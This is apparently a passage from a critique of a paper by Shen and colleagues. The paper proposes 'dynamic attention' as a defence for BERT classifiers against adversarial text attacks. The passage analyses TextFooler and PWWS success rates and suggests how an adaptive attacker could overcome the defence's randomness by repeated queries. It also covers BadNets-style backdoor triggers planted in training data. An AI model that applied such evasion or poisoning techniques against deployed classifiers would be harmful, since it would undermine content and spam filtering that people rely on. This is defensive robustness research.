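| TextFooler | 90.6 | 66.5 | 53.4 | 58.7 |
| PWWS | 87.3 | 67.0 | 40.6 | 42.3 |

Dropout and retraining correct 41% to 59% of the texts without targeting attention. Restoring the original attention corrects about 30 percentage points more, and only this additional gain needs an explanation specific to attention. The comparison is rough because the first column covers only texts whose tokens matched. Its percentages are also consistent with very small samples, such as 20 of 23, 29 of 32 and 48 of 55 texts.

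The additional 30 points could still have a different cause. The original attention weights were computed from the original words, so they can carry information about those words. For a text of 36 tokens, 24 layers with 16 heads each have almost 500,000 weights, and a pattern in the later layers might indicate that the original review was positive. Using those weights would then help the network by giving it information about the correct label. Using weights from a different positive review of the same length would test this. Combining the altered text's attention with the original words would test whether the shift in attention is enough to cause the error. If the network still classified the original words correctly, an attack would need the new words as well.

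### Direct, transferred and repeated attacks

The table shows the percentage of attacked texts on which TextFooler succeeded. Each cell gives dynamic attention first and dropout second. In the last two columns, the attacker builds the texts against unprotected BERT and submits each one to the protected network, either once or up to ten times. Each figure in those columns is the success rate against unprotected BERT multiplied by the share of the successful texts that also fool the protected network.

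| Dataset | Unprotected BERT | Direct attack | Transferred, one try | Transferred, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 47.5 | 52.9 / 45.2 | 15.9 / 22.1 | 22.6 / 44.3 |
| Toxic tweets | 41.7 | 45.3 / 49.2 | 26.1 / 29.0 | 34.0 / 41.2 |
| Enron spam | 44.0 | 16.0 / 14.2 | 16.6 / 17.2 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

Dynamic attention helps against a direct attack only on Enron, and dropout does slightly better there. The Enron result probably comes from randomness rather than from attention, because TextFooler has trouble measuring which words matter when the network's output varies from run to run. The transferred attack supports this explanation. Texts built against a different version of the network do as well as the direct attack when given one try and much better when given ten. They should have failed too if the protected network were as hard to fool as the direct attack suggests.

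The other attacks gave similar results, though PWWS succeeded less often on Amazon reviews with dynamic attention (55%) than without it (61%). Dynamic attention helped more when Shen and colleagues prefix-tuned BERT, lowering TextFooler's success rate from 78% to 67% and PWWS's from 88% to 64%. The success of direct attacks may also be partly luck, since only a quarter of the TextFooler texts that fooled the dynamic network on Amazon did so again when resubmitted.

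Dynamic attention outperforms dropout when an attacker can submit a transferred text repeatedly. After ten tries, it is ahead by 22 points on Amazon, 7 on the tweets and 4 on Enron. It also makes the network's confidence less variable. For adversarial Amazon texts, the standard deviation was 0.10 with dynamic attention and 0.37 with dropout, so a weaker dropout might close some of the gap.

It is also unclear whether the choice of tokens to mask matters. If each of the 24 layers masked a random 15% of the tokens, 98% of the altered words would be masked in at least one layer. Dynamic attention's masking of "Grande" in layer 22 is therefore weak evidence that the method targets altered words. Tuck and Verma (2025) more recently found that attention was hardly better than chance at locating altered words in RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which is further reason to doubt the choice. Masking the same number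 of random tokens would be a simple control.

### Attackers who know about the masking

Shen and colleagues also test attacks adapted to the defense. One accepts only altered texts in which BERT attends to mostly the same tokens as in the original, so that masking also removes useful words. Another accepts only texts that spread attention evenly, which makes the altered words harder to select for masking. They report that adapting the attacks slightly raises their success rate against fine-tuned BERT but not against the prefix-tuned and prompt-tuned versions.

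The results in their table are less favourable. When attackers used TextFooler to build texts with evenly spread attention against unprotected BERT, 55% of those texts also fooled the fine-tuned network with dynamic attention, compared with 34% for the ordinary attack. The share rose from 40% to 51% for the prefix-tuned network and from 42% to 55% for the prompt-tuned one. But such texts are hard to find. The even-attention attack succeeded on only 6.9% of reviews against unprotected fine-tuned BERT, so it fooled the protected network on about 4% of all attacked reviews, compared with 16% for the ordinary attack.

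The defence therefore withstands these two attacks, but both attacks restrict their search instead of compensating for the randomness. A stronger attacker could submit each candidate ten times and average the answers, which would cut the random variation by about two thirds. This would take ten times as many queries, so a service that limits queries would still have some protection.

A test with random noise also suggests that the masking doesn't make the network itself more stable. Shen and colleagues disturbed the vectors of 10% of the tokens 500 times and counted the texts that the network classified correctly every time. Unprotected BERT did best. Dynamic attention kept 98% of BERT's robustness, and dropout kept 83%.

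Attention seems to matter more when someone has planted a trigger in the training data. In the BadNets attack, the attacker adds training texts that contain a particular trigger and all have the same label, so the network learns a spurious link between the two. The trigger then worked on every test text, but dynamic attention reduced the trigger's success rate to below 10%. Dropout had little effect, so randomness can't explain the improvement. Dynamic attention probably masked the trigger because the trigger received a lot of attention. Against another attack, which ties triggers to chosen internal vectors before fine-tuning, dynamic attention weakened only some of the nine triggers.
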